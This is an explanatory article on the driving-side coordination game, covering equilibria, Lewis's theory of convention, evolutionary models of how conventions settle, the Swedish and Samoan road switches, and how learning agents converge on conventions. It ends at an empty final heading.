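# Driving on the Left or the Right: a Coordination Game with Two Equilibria, and How Learning Agents Infer Which One a Population Plays

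## The driving game and its equilibria

The driving game is a standard example in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Two drivers approach each other on a road wide enough for two cars, and each chooses to keep left or right without being able to ask the other first. They pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they meet head-on. Neither side is better in itself. Britain drives on the left and the United States on the right, and traffic flows in both.

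Philosophers use the game to explain what a convention is. David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), included drivers on winding two-lane roads among his first examples, along with people trying to meet in a town and campers looking for firewood. Machine learning researchers use the game because an agent that joins an existing population can know the exact payoff of every outcome and still not know which side of the road to take.

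### Costs and best responses

Let c > 0 be the loss each driver bears when their choices do not match. In each cell below, the first number is Driver 1's loss and the second is Driver 2's.

| | Driver 2 keeps own left | Driver 2 keeps own right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 keeps own left** | 0, 0 | c, c |
| **Driver 1 keeps own right** | c, c | 0, 0 |

Many texts use payoffs to be maximised instead of costs to be minimised. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates Lewis's basic game with a payoff of 1 to each player for a match and 0 for a miss, and gives the two sides of the road as one interpretation. This is the same game, since subtracting each payoff from 1 and multiplying by c gives the cost table.

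A driver's best response is the action that serves that driver best given what the other driver does. In this game, it is always to match the other driver, keeping to one's own left if the other keeps to theirs, and likewise for the right. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. We can therefore test each of the four cells by checking whether either driver would gain by switching sides alone.

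When both drivers keep left, each pays 0, and either one who switched alone would pay c. The cell is an equilibrium. The same check works when both keep right. When Driver 1 keeps left and Driver 2 keeps right, both pay c, and either could bring the cost down to 0 by switching alone, so the cell is not an equilibrium; nor is its mirror image. (If both act on that thought at the same moment they swap sides and are still on a collision course, as people do when they meet in a corridor.)

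### The third equilibrium

Drivers could also pick a side at random. Suppose that Driver 2 keeps right with probability p. Driver 1 then faces two expected costs:

- keeping right costs (1 − p)c, because Driver 2 is on the left with probability 1 − p;
- keeping left costs pc.

Driver 1 will randomise only if left and right give the same expected loss, which happens only when p is one half. The same reasoning applies to driver 2. So there is exactly one equilibrium in which the drivers randomise, and in it each picks either side with probability one half. The four combinations of sides are then equally likely, and two of them are mismatches, so half of all meetings end in a collision and each driver's expected loss is c/2. With c = 100, that is 50 per meeting, compared with 0 in either of the other equilibria.

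This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because, against a driver who tosses a coin, keeping left and keeping right both have an expected loss of 50, so neither driver gains by changing. But the equilibrium is unstable. If Driver 2 favors the right even slightly, with p = 0.51, Driver 1's expected loss is 49 from keeping right and 51 from keeping left, so Driver 1 should always keep right.

### From two drivers to a population

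The same algebra applies to a whole population if drivers meet at random and p is the share who keep right. Keeping right is best when (1 − p)c is less than pc, or when p exceeds one half. If 90 per cent of drivers keep right and c = 100, a newcomer's expected loss per meeting is 10 on the right and 90 on the left. Lewis stated the rule in words, saying that a driver should take the side most others take, or either side if they are more or less equally divided.

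The loss c from a mismatch cancels out of the comparison, so the threshold stays at one half whether a mismatch means a scraped door or a death. Higher stakes therefore don't change which side is the better choice.

One can also read p as a single driver's confidence that the next car will be on the right. Lewis used it this way and showed how the threshold moves when the payoffs of the two options differ. In one of his examples, the first option yields 3 if the other player matches it and −26 if not, while the second yields 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. The first option is better only when 3p − 26(1 − p) is greater than 1 − p, which means p must be above 0.9. A player who is 80 per cent sure that the other will choose the first option should still choose the second.

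### Own sides and fixed sides

So far "left" and "right" have meant each driver's own left and own right. Take a road that runs east and west, and name its two sides north and south instead. An eastbound driver who keeps right is on the south side; a westbound driver who keeps right is on the north side. The cars and the collisions are as before, but the table looks like this:

| | Westbound driver on north side | Westbound driver on south side |
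|---|---|---|
| **Eastbound driver on north side** | c, c | 0, 0 |
| **Eastbound driver on south side** | 0, 0 | c, c |

Under this description, the drivers must choose different actions. Game theorists would call this an anti-coordination game and the one in the first table a coordination game, though both describe the same road. Lewis thought the distinction was spurious because actions can be described in many ways and no description has a compelling claim to priority. His main example was a dropped telephone call. If the actions are "call back" and "wait", the two people must do different things. If the actions are "call back if and only if you placed the original call" and "call back if and only if you did not", they must do the same thing. Lewis himself described driving both ways within two paragraphs, writing that Americans do not want to be in the same lane as oncoming cars and that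 they prefer to drive on the same side as everyone else.

The frame in which a learner observes the road determines what it has to learn from recorded positions, though the choice of frame makes no difference to someone who already knows how to drive. In the frame of own sides, the single rule "keep right" covers every driver. In the frame of fixed sides, the same convention requires a rule that depends on heading (south if eastbound, north if westbound). If traffic is equal in both directions, half of all cars are on the south side under either convention, so a count of cars by side that omits their headings cannot distinguish the two, however long it runs. A record of eastbound cars alone reveals the convention, but a learner could infer from it the rule "stay on the south side" and wrongly apply that rule while driving west.

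### When one side costs more

The two sides are never exactly equal in practice. Most cars in a country have the steering wheel on one side, most people are right-handed, and the police fine drivers who take the wrong lane. Suppose that keeping left carries an extra cost d at every meeting, whatever the other driver does. Keeping right still costs (1 − p)c, while keeping left now costs pc + d. Keeping right is best when

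(1 − p)c < pc + d, that is, when p > 1/2 − d/(2c).

With c = 100 and d = 2, the threshold is 0.49. If 49 per cent of drivers keep right, a driver's expected loss is 51 on either side. On the right, all 51 comes from mismatches, while on the left, 49 comes from mismatches and 2 from the surcharge. This small bias lowers the threshold by one percentage point, from 0.50, and has no other effect on the choice.

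Keeping left remains an equilibrium under much larger biases than that. When everybody keeps left, each driver loses d, and one who moves right alone loses c, so staying left is best as long as d is below c. At d = 50 the threshold has dropped to 0.25, but a lone driver on the right would still lose 100 to avoid losing 50. Everyone would be better off if all of them moved together, as whole countries have done, but no one gains by moving first. Keeping right becomes best regardless of what the others do only when d exceeds c, and the drivers then no longer face a coordination problem.

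Lewis made the same argument without the algebra. He wrote that the highway patrol gives American drivers a separate reason to keep right, but that if he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would too, "highway patrol or no highway patrol". This claims that fines are small compared with the harm of a head-on collision, which seems true of any ordinary fine.

Unlike a difference between the sides of the road, a difference in how much people lose in a collision does not move the threshold. A cyclist loses more in a collision with a lorry than the lorry driver does, but each compares (1 − p)c with pc, where c is their own loss. The c cancels, so both have a threshold of one half.

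### Two neighbouring games

In the stag hunt, an example that goes back to Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag together or hares alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), in its 2024 revision, gives a two-person version in which both get 2 if both hunt stag, a hare is worth 1 whatever the other person does, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and the first is better for both players. A player who knows only the payoffs can weigh the stag's higher value against the hare's safety.

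In the battle of the sexes, two people want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. If they meet, the one whose favourite they chose gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they fail to meet, both get 0. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium in which both randomise, but each then expects only 2/3, less than the 1 from meeting at the other's favourite. If they let a coin toss they can both see choose the restaurant, each expects 3/2. The economist Robert Aumann called such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium, and traffic lights coordinate drivers at a crossing in much this way.

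When the two sides are equally good, neither equilibrium of the driving game is more valuable or safer than the other, and the drivers have nothing to bargain over. This makes the game the clearest case of the difficulty of choosing between equilibria, because the payoff table gives a player no reason to prefer one side.

### What Lewis meant by a convention

Lewis, an American philosopher, was interested mainly in language. The Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine had argued that the rules of language could not be conventions, because conventions are agreements and nobody ever agreed on the rules, or could have without already having a language. Lewis answered that coordination needs expectations that fit together, and that agreement is only one way to produce them. Drivers keep right because they expect others to keep right, however that expectation arose.

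The version of his definition that later writers mostly discuss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, has five clauses. Applied to keeping right, it calls the practice a convention of a population if the following hold whenever members of that population meet on the road:

1. Every driver keeps right.
2. Every driver expects the rest to keep right.
3. The drivers have roughly the same preferences over all the combinations of sides that could occur.
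4. Each driver prefers that everyone keep right, provided that all the others, or all but one, do so.
5. Each driver would likewise prefer that everyone keep left, if all or all but one did that.

All this must also be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on upwards.

The fourth clause requires more than a Nash equilibrium, in which no player wishes he had acted differently. It requires what Lewis called a coordination equilibrium, in which no player wishes the other had acted differently either. The two can differ in games with conflict, where one player may be glad to see another break the pattern. They coincide on the road, because a driver who strays onto the wrong side puts both cars at risk. Lewis also required at least two "proper" equilibria, in which each player strictly prefers his part to any alternative. Both drivers keeping left and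 both keeping right are proper equilibria, but coin-tossing is not, since a coin-tosser is indifferent between the sides.

The fifth clause captures arbitrariness, and the calculation with d shows how much inequality it allows. A left convention with a surcharge of 2 still satisfies it. Some later philosophers treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, and one measure, due to Cailin O'Connor, depends on how likely each outcome was to emerge. In the driving game, if a population started from a share p drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and then moved toward whichever side was better, it would end on the right 51 per cent of the time with d = 2 and 75 per cent with d = 50. Keeping right would be an equilibrium in both cases, but it would be less arbitrary when d = 50.

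Almost every part of the definition has its critics. Lewis relaxed the demand for perfect conformity, which no real road would meet. Margaret Gilbert objected that conventions concern what people ought to do as well as what they do. Tyler Burge objected to the requirement that participants know of an alternative, because an isolated people who believe that theirs is the only possible language still speak it by convention. Burge seems right about roads too, since a driver who has never heard of left-hand traffic still keeps right by convention. These disputes matter to an account of what conventions are, but much less to a newcomer who needs to know where the next car will be. For that purpose, it is enough to define a convention as the equilibrium that a population actually plays when more than one is possible.

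### Focal points and precedent

If the payoffs do not select an equilibrium, drivers need another basis for choosing one, and reasoning about each other does not provide it by itself. I should keep right if you will; you will if you expect me to; you expect me to if you think that I expect you to. Lewis followed this regress through several levels and concluded that such reasoning can only pass along an expectation that already exists.

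Thomas Schelling, an economist whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) supplied much of Lewis's material, found that people often coordinate anyway. He asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal, which is no better a place to meet than many others. Schelling called such solutions focal points. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on his work, students in his classroom experiments found focal points more often than theory predicted, and the ability to find them appears to depend on common frames of reference.

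That dependence limits how much focal points can help a stranger. In Lewis's account, a focal solution need not be good, but it must stand out in some way that the players notice and expect each other to notice. Neither side stands out in the cost table, because swapping the words "left" and "right" leaves it unchanged. Whatever makes one side conspicuous has to come from outside the game, and a newcomer from another country, or a machine trained somewhere else, may not share it.

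Lewis considered precedent the most important source of salience, since people repeat what worked last time. His example is close to the learning problem. Someone who has driven all over the United States and seen many people drive on the right and none on the left may infer that nearly everyone there drives on the right. He may also infer that an oncoming driver has seen much the same, even if the two have never seen any of the same cars. The inference assumes that the sample was not abnormal.

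It also assumes that the observer generalises in the right way. Lewis pointed out that any precedent fits countless analogies. If I placed yesterday's call and rang back when it dropped, the precedent could be that I ring back or that the original caller does. These rules give different answers if you placed today's call. Similarly, an observer who has seen only eastbound cars driving on the right could infer either "stay on the south side" or "keep to your own right". Lewis's remedy was varied precedents, which rule out analogies that fit only some of them. Here, seeing a few westbound cars would be enough.

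### The problem for a learning agent

An agent that arrives in a country knowing the payoff table, but not which side local drivers use, has an expected loss of c/2 at its first encounter with another car, whichever side it picks. It can reduce this loss by learning how local drivers behave, but not by learning more about the payoffs. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) describes this problem for artificial agents. Cars that train together in a simulator may learn never to hit one another and still drive on the wrong side for the society they enter.

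Real driving involves a series of choices, so work of this kind uses Markov games. A Markov game has players, a set of states (where every car is and how fast it is moving), a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward for each player. A policy is a player's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. Lerer and Peysakhovich call two conventions incompatible if combining one player's policy from the first with the other players' policies from the second does not produce an equilibrium. The simplest example is one driver keeping left while the others keep right.

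The newcomer learns from demonstrations, which are recorded situations, each paired with the action an observed driver took. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a policy directly to these pairs so that it predicts the driver's action from the situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) first infers from the same demonstrations a reward that would make the drivers' behaviour rational, then derives a policy from that reward.

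## How populations settle on a side and change it

Drivers can come to share a side of the road without anyone choosing it for them. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, H. Peyton Young (1993) showed that a group can learn to play a coordination game with no common knowledge and only a little rationality. These assumptions are much weaker than those in Lewis's definition, which makes the result more believable for real traffic.

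### Adaptive play

Young called the process adaptive play. In each period, players are drawn at random from a large population for one game, which here involves two drivers about to meet on the road. Each driver looks at a sample of other drivers' recent choices and chooses the best response to it. The two new choices then enter the record, and the oldest entries drop out. Drivers use recent traffic to predict what the next car will do, without trying to work out what its driver is thinking.

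A small example shows how a population settles on a side. Suppose the record holds the last 12 cars, each driver hears about three of them at random, and neither side has an advantage over the other. A driver keeps right after hearing of two or three right-keeping cars, and left otherwise. If eight of the 12 cars kept right, 168 of the 220 possible samples of three contain at least two right-keeping cars. The next driver therefore keeps right with probability 0.76, although only 0.67 of the cars in the record did. If ten of the 12 kept right, the probability is 0.95. If 11 did, it is 1, because no sample can contain two left-keeping cars.

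A lead therefore tends to grow, though a few unrepresentative samples can reverse it early on. From an even start, the population is equally likely to settle on either side. Once all 12 cars in the record have kept right, every sample shows only cars keeping right, so no driver has a reason to keep left.

Two drivers who each reacted only to the other's last move could keep switching sides at the same time forever, like the people in the corridor. Random samples break this cycle because drivers who have heard about different cars eventually stop switching together, and one side becomes more common.

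### Mistakes and the long run

Young's drivers also make occasional mistakes, so no convention is permanent. He asked where the population spends its time as the probability of a mistake shrinks towards zero. A state that keeps a positive probability in that limit is stochastically stable. As Bokrantz explains in an essay on the model, Young proved that every stochastically stable state is a convention, which rules out a population that stays mixed. Counting the mistakes needed to leave each convention shows which ones are stochastically stable.

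If everyone in the small version starts on the right, a driver will go left on purpose only after hearing of two left-keeping cars, so one mistake is not enough to cause a switch. If two of the last 12 cars went left by mistake, the next driver has a 1 in 22 chance of hearing about both, in which case that driver deliberately goes left too. The left can then spread with no further mistakes. Switching from left to right also takes two mistakes, so both conventions are stochastically stable when neither side is favoured. Over a very long run, the population spends half its time on each side, in long unbroken stretches.

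The number of mistakes needed to switch conventions changes when one side carries an extra penalty. Suppose a mismatch carries a penalty of 100 and keeping left adds a penalty of 50 to every meeting. Keeping right is then best whenever more than a quarter of the other cars do it, so a driver who samples three cars will keep right if even one of them does. A single mistake can therefore start the move from left to right, while the move back needs three. If each driver errs one time in 20, three given drivers all err one time in 8,000. The ratio between these probabilities grows without limit as mistakes become rarer, so only the right-hand convention is stochastically stable.

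Even a surcharge of 2 can have this effect. It puts the threshold at 0.49. If drivers hear about three cars, switching sides still takes two mistakes in either direction. If they hear about four, an even split now favours the right, so leaving the left takes two mistakes and leaving the right takes three. An advantage that is too small to matter to almost any driver at almost any meeting can therefore still determine which side the population uses in the long run.

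Economists call the favoured equilibrium risk dominant. In a symmetric game with two options, it is the one a player should choose if the other player is equally likely to choose either. It can be worse for everyone than the other equilibrium. In a stag hunt where a shared stag is worth 1.5 to each hunter and a hare is worth 1, hunting stag is best only if the other hunter does so with probability above two thirds. Mistakes shift the hunters from stag to hare more easily than from hare to stag, so in the long run they hunt hare, although both would do better hunting stag.

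### How many drivers have to err at once

In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, published in the same issue of *Econometrica*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) reached the same prediction for such games with a different model. Their population is finite, and its members do not sample a record of past play. The strategy that is currently doing better gains followers, and random changes of strategy, which they call mutations, can occur in every period.

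This version makes it easy to calculate how long a convention lasts. Suppose that a village has ten drivers, that all of them keep right, and that each sees what the whole village did in the last round. Neither side costs more, and each driver errs independently with probability 0.05. The village moves to the left only if more than half of the drivers err in the same round, which means six or more. The probability is

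Σ (k = 6 to 10) C(10, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10 − k) ≈ 0.00000275,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick the k drivers who err. That is about 3 in a million, and the term for exactly six errors makes up 97 per cent of it. For 20 drivers, 11 or more have to err together, and the same sum from 11 to 20 gives about 5 in ten billion. With one round a day, the ten drivers would wait about 1,000 years on average for such a day, and the 20 about 5 million years. (Five errors among the ten, which would leave everybody indifferent, are more likely, at about 6 in 100,000.)

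With the surcharge of 50 back on the left, three errors among ten drivers are enough to end a left-hand convention, which happens about once in 87 rounds. Ending a right-hand convention takes eight errors, which has a probability of about 1.6 in a billion per round.

The prediction that a population will settle on the side with the higher payoff assumes that drivers err equally often under both conventions. If the two sides have equal payoffs but each of the ten drivers errs with probability 0.10 on the left and 0.05 on the right, the left-hand convention breaks down about 53 times as often as the right-hand one. The population will then drive on the right most of the time, even though the payoffs don't favor either side.

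The long waiting times also depend on drivers leaving the old side independently of each other. When a rumour or a royal decree reaches many drivers at once, their decisions are linked, so the chance that they all switch is no longer the product of many small probabilities. Group size also matters, and ten drivers who mostly meet each other can change sides thousands of times more easily than 20 who all mix. Local traffic should therefore produce a patchwork of rules, while wider mixing should produce a single rule that hardly ever changes by accident.

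### The European rule of the road

Road history offers some support for the idea that different regions can settle on different sides. *Switching conventions* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a statement in a 1903 Baedeker travel guide that the rule of the road varied between parts of Italy. In Canada, Quebec and Ontario originally drove on the right and the rest of the country on the left. The prairie provinces adopted the right when settlers arrived, but British Columbia did not, and Newfoundland and Labrador drove on the left until 1947, shortly before joining Canada.

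In *The Economics of Convention*, Young (1996) argued that conventions often grow out of many accumulated precedents. His two main illustrations were driving in Europe and sharecropping contracts.

Governments, as well as precedent, influenced which side people used. According to the historian Amanda Foreman, in *A Brief History of Driving on the Left*, Britain issued a directive to keep left in 1773 because the spread of horse ownership had made its streets disorderly. France switched to the right during the Revolution, and Napoleon then required the countries of his empire to do the same. It is much less certain why people first favoured one side. In *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, Baldwin, a US Department of Transportation official, mentions as possible reasons the need to keep the sword hand free and the difference between driving a coach from its seat and riding one of the horses,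 but he calls the reasons "clouded in antiquity".

Baldwin lists Austria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia as changing to the right between 1930 and 1941, and by September 1967 every country on the European mainland drove on the right. In Europe, only the islands of Britain, Ireland, Cyprus, Malta and Iceland still drove on the left, and Iceland changed in 1968.

Countries that share a land border can drive on different sides, because motorists can follow one rule at home and the other abroad. A country that differs from its neighbors does face disadvantages, such as confused visitors and cars built for the wrong side. These work like the surcharge d in the previous section, which gives no driver a reason to switch first unless it exceeds the loss from a collision. A country can therefore stay on the less favorable side for decades.

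The history fits the model's explanation of why conventions persist better than its explanation of why they change. In adaptive play, a convention changes when enough independent mistakes happen to accumulate. In Europe, the change more often came from a revolution or an order from the authorities. There are also few cases, and they are not all independent, because some countries copied their neighbours or were conquered by them.

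### Sweden, 3 September 1967

A population can stay in an equilibrium with drawbacks for a long time, as Sweden did. Its first ordinance on left-hand traffic dated from 1734, according to Popular Science, and it still drove on the left after all the surrounding nations had come to drive on the right. Most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left because manufacturers built them for other markets, so drivers sat next to the kerb and had a poor view past the vehicle ahead.

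Sweden's Parliament had first considered a bill to change sides about 40 years earlier. In a referendum in 1955, 83 per cent voted to stay on the left. Baldwin reports that official estimates of the cost of changing rose from 16 million kronor in 1943 to 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959; the change eventually cost over 600 million, or about $120 million. In May 1963, Parliament voted for the change by almost six to one.

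The main argument for Sweden's switch to driving on the right was international traffic. Vehicles crossed the Swedish border 1.5 million times in 1955, and forecasters expected 15 to 20 million crossings by 1970. Accidents involving Swedes abroad and foreigners in Sweden were both rising faster than crossings, and officials assumed the difference in rules was the cause.

A national commission then spent four years on preparation. Road crews replaced or added about 220,000 signs and altered some 800 sets of traffic lights. They painted the new lane markings in white next to the old yellow ones, and drivers were told to follow the yellow lines until the switch and the white lines after it. The commission decided against training people to drive on the right beforehand. In simulator tests, drivers who went from left to right and back made more mistakes than drivers who had stayed on the left.

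At 4:50 on a Sunday morning, all vehicles on the road had to stop, cross to the other side and wait until 5:00. The authorities had cut speed limits, from 50 to 40 kilometres an hour in towns, and nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings to help pedestrians.

Baldwin reports that in the first two months after the switch, fatal accidents were well below the usual rate for the season and total accidents were about average. Injuries to cyclists and moped riders were above average in the first few weeks. Popular Science gives 1,077 road deaths for 1967 against 1,313 in 1965, a fall of 18 per cent; Viewpoint Vancouver (2018) gives 1,313 for 1966. But Swedes drove on the left for the first eight months of 1967, so the annual total covers both conventions. Even in the later months, the effect of changing sides is hard to separate from the effects of lower speed limits, new priority rules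 and unusually careful driving. Total deaths rose gradually in the following years, although deaths per car continued to fall.

These figures suggest that a country with two million vehicles could change sides without a surge in road deaths, but they cannot show that the right is safer. Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, tried to isolate the effect of which side the steering wheel is on. After 1967, Sweden and other European countries all drove on the right in cars with the wheel on the left. Roesel built a weighted average of the other countries that matched Sweden's accident figures in that period, then compared it with Sweden in the earlier years, when only Sweden drove on the left. He estimated that right-hand traffic cut the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30 per cent, and that an earlier change would have saved more than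 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966.

The estimate depends on the match holding in the earlier years and on no other change affecting Sweden's risk relative to the other countries at about the same time. Roesel told Popular Science that the change of side was the likely cause, rather than lower speeds or other safety measures. If he is right, the benefit came from putting the driver near the middle of the road, so a country where cars have the steering wheel on the right would not gain it by switching to the right.

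Habits took longer to change than the signs. A survey for the official commission found that the average driver had gone back to the left at least once. By late October, about twice as many pedestrians were looking the wrong way first as before the switch.

### Samoa, 7 September 2009

Samoa switched from driving on the right to driving on the left. McTiernan and Hillier (2010), in *Assessing the likely road safety implications of the Samoan road switch*, say the main reasons were to get cheaper and better second-hand cars from overseas and to align with most of the country's neighbours. About 170,000 Samoans lived in Australia and New Zealand, where people drive on the left, compared with about 180,000 people in Samoa. The government hoped that Samoans in those two countries would send cars to their relatives.

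Most of Samoa's vehicles were designed for driving on the right, the side the country was leaving. In its ruling on a challenge to the change, the Supreme Court of Samoa (2009) counted 14,541 left-hand-drive vehicles out of 18,789, or 77 per cent. Whereas Sweden's switch had put drivers next to the centre line, Samoa's moved most of them away from it, which by Roesel's reasoning should have raised the risk until the fleet changed.

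People Against Switching Sides had brought the case, arguing that the change threatened the constitutional right to life. The government described a 248-day plan that included visits to more than 150 primary schools, arrows painted on the main roads, speed humps, a practice course and special duties for about 380 of the country's 440 police. It also cut speed limits by 10 miles per hour. One of the applicants' experts, Thomas Triggs of Monash University, called the preparations "marginal" and compared them unfavourably with Sweden's four-year campaign.

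Ten days before the change, the judge allowed it to go ahead. He accepted that it would probably lead to more accidents but did not find enough evidence that it would lead to more deaths. Compensation records for 2003 to 2008 listed 351 accidents and 97 deaths, and in most years the two numbers had not moved together. The records are weak evidence that accidents could rise without deaths rising too, because with about 19 deaths a year, chance alone can change the annual count by several, enough to hide a real link.

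The Independent wrote that no crashes were reported on the day of the switch. A year later, a correspondent for RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, said that there had been fatal accidents but that careless driving, not the change of side, had caused most of them. That is hard to check, because carelessness and unfamiliarity with the new side can both contribute to the same crash. A Samoa Observer editorial, *Road safety begins with you and me*, puts the number of people killed between 2009 and 2010 at more than 50. At the earlier rate, about 39 people would have died in two years. But if the newspaper's figure covers both full years, it includes eight months when people still drove on the right. The numbers are also small enough for chance to explain much of the difference, so they neither confirm nor rule out the applicants' fears.

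### What the law adds

The authorities set the date on which each change took effect, which suggests an objection to this account. Perhaps drivers keep to their side because the law requires it, and convention has little to do with it.

As Lewis's remark about the highway patrol implies, an ordinary fine would not keep a driver on a side that everyone else had left. But from the law, every driver also knew which side the others had been told to take, and on what date. On that Sunday morning, a Swedish driver who thought that more than half of the others would cross over had sufficient reason to do the same, even without a fine. The law selected an equilibrium, and from then on drivers kept to it mostly because of the danger of oncoming traffic.

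A seat-belt law lacks this support. A driver who ignores it gives up some protection, but the loss does not depend on whether other drivers wear belts, so widespread disobedience gives nobody a new reason to comply. Transport Business' *Samoa switches sides* reports that very few Samoans obeyed the seat-belt law before the change. Drivers who had ignored that law for years still switched sides of the road in a single morning.

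The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reminders, because most of the Samoan police force was assigned to the change. Sweden's volunteers are better evidence that reminders work, since they had no police powers, though Sweden had police as well. Most of the Swedes who drifted back to the left did so out of forgetfulness rather than defiance, even though they had a good reason to keep right and the law required it.

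A law can also coordinate drivers faster than precedent does. Under adaptive play, a stranger has to hear about several recent meetings before choosing a side, and may by chance hear about unrepresentative ones. With a published rule, everyone can look up the same answer. The rule still has to match what drivers do, because a visitor who follows a statute that everyone else ignores will drive into oncoming traffic.

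## What agents learn without demonstrations

Agents that train only with one another in a simulator have no traffic rule to look up and no local traffic to watch, so they can learn only from the reward that follows each choice. That is enough for them to stop colliding, but the side they settle on depends on how they happened to start.

### Gradient learning with two drivers

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. One common form, gradient ascent, changes each number in a policy by a small amount in the direction that raises the expected reward. In a single meeting of the driving game, a policy needs only one number, the probability of keeping right. Call it p for Driver 1 and q for Driver 2. Both drivers lose c when one keeps right and the other keeps left, so each has an expected loss of

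c[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

The reward is the negative of this loss. Driver 1's gradient is the reward's derivative with respect to p, c(2q − 1), and Driver 2's is the derivative with respect to q, c(2p − 1). Driver 1 therefore moves towards the right whenever Driver 2 keeps right more than half the time, whatever Driver 1's own habit is.

In one example, a pair of drivers starts at p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, with c = 1, and each driver moves by a tenth of the gradient at every step.

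| Step | p | q | p + q − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | −0.100 |
| 1 | 0.560 | 0.320 | −0.120 |
| 2 | 0.524 | 0.332 | −0.144 |
| 3 | 0.490 | 0.337 | −0.173 |
| 8 | 0.310 | 0.260 | −0.430 |
| 12 | 0.065 | 0.044 | −0.892 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

At first each driver's policy shifts towards the other's. Driver 1's shifts faster because Driver 2's habit of keeping left is stronger than Driver 1's habit of keeping right, and by the third step Driver 1 keeps right less than half the time. From then on both gradients push the drivers towards keeping left, and at step 13 both keep left every time.

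Adding and subtracting the two gradients shows why. The sum p + q changes at the rate 2c(p + q − 1), and the difference p − q changes at the rate −2c(p − q). The two probabilities therefore move closer together, while their sum moves further from 1 unless it starts there. Both drivers end up on the right if the sum starts above 1 and on the left if it starts below 1. If it starts at exactly 1, as with 0.7 and 0.3, they approach the equilibrium in which each chooses either side with equal probability. In real training they would not stay there, because agents estimate gradients from a limited number of trials, and any error that moves the sum away from 1 will grow.

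If p and q start at random between 0 and 1, half of all pairs end up on the left and half on the right, so the two equilibria have basins of attraction of the same size. Lerer and Peysakhovich, who analyse a related learning rule, use this term for the starting points from which learning leads to a given equilibrium.

Penalizing one side more than the other changes the sizes of the basins but does not necessarily remove either. An extra penalty d for keeping left adds d to both gradients and moves the dividing line to p + q = 1 − d/c. With c = 100 and d = 50, one pair in eight still ends on the left.

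### Larger groups

In a larger group, each agent has to match many others who are also learning. *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) simulated 100 agents, with two meeting at random in each round. Both gained 1 if their actions matched and lost 1 if they did not. An agent changed its action when the alternative had earned more in total over the period it remembered. For example, an agent that has always kept right, and has met two cars keeping left and one keeping right, has a total of −1 for the right and 0 for the left, so it switches to the left.

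In this game, an agent following the rule copies whichever side it has met more often. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the probability that the group has reached a convention approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. Once the group reaches a convention, it never leaves it, because these agents, unlike the drivers in Young's adaptive play, make no mistakes.

They also found that forgetting can help agents agree. After 800 rounds, or about 16 meetings per agent, more than 85 per cent of the agents agreed in 3,010 of 4,000 trials. When agents cleared their memories each time they changed sides, the figure rose to 3,298. Old memories slow a group down because they describe cars that may have switched since. Even so, the time any rule of this kind needs grows at least in proportion to n log n for n agents, because an agent that starts on the wrong side cannot change until chance picks it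 for a meeting.

Shoham and Tennenholtz did not allow a rule to refer to actions by name. They pointed out that a designer who knew the choice would be between left and right could program every agent to keep right. Their restriction suits designers who cannot foresee the choice, and their example is a group of factory robots that must all use the same one of two attachment widgets, both invented after the robots were built. A driving agent that learns only from collisions is in much the same position, because swapping the names of the two sides would not change its rewards.

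In *Understanding the Emergence of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, Walker and Wooldridge (1995) compared 16 such rules. Their 100 agents searched a grid for food and had to agree whether the agent to the right, to the left, above or below had precedence. After about 300 interactions, the average share of agents following the most popular convention ranged from 73 to 99 per cent, depending on the rule. Copying the majority gave 75 per cent. The best rule also let agents pass on their memories of a convention to others once they had seen it often enough. Full agreement was harder to reach than in a fixed group because agents could die and their replacements started with a random convention.

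Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, studied agents that learn a policy from repeated games with many different partners. A companion paper by Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2007), *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, applied the same approach to choosing a side of the road. The 225 agents were placed on a 15-by-15 grid, and both drivers received a payoff of 4 if they chose the same side and −1 if they didn't. Agents choosing at random would average 1.5. The researchers counted a norm as established once the average payoff reached 3.5, because the agents still occasionally acted at random, which kept the average below 4.

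Over 50 runs, driving on the left and driving on the right emerged about equally often. Groups settled faster when agents met only their nearest neighbours than when anyone could meet anyone. In one illustrated run, the agents were still exploring at round 145. By round 480, many more had settled when each had four neighbours than when all 225 could meet. Repeated meetings with the same few cars gave each agent more influence over the others.

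With these neighbourhoods, the illustrated populations came to share a single norm, even with one agent that always drove on the left and another that always drove on the right. Italy, by contrast, once had a patchwork of local rules. But the neighbourhoods overlapped, so a habit could spread across the whole grid. Mukherjee and colleagues note that Sen and Airiau found that two populations can develop different norms when they seldom interact. Separate training runs are an extreme case, since their agents never meet.

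### Lanes in a driving simulator

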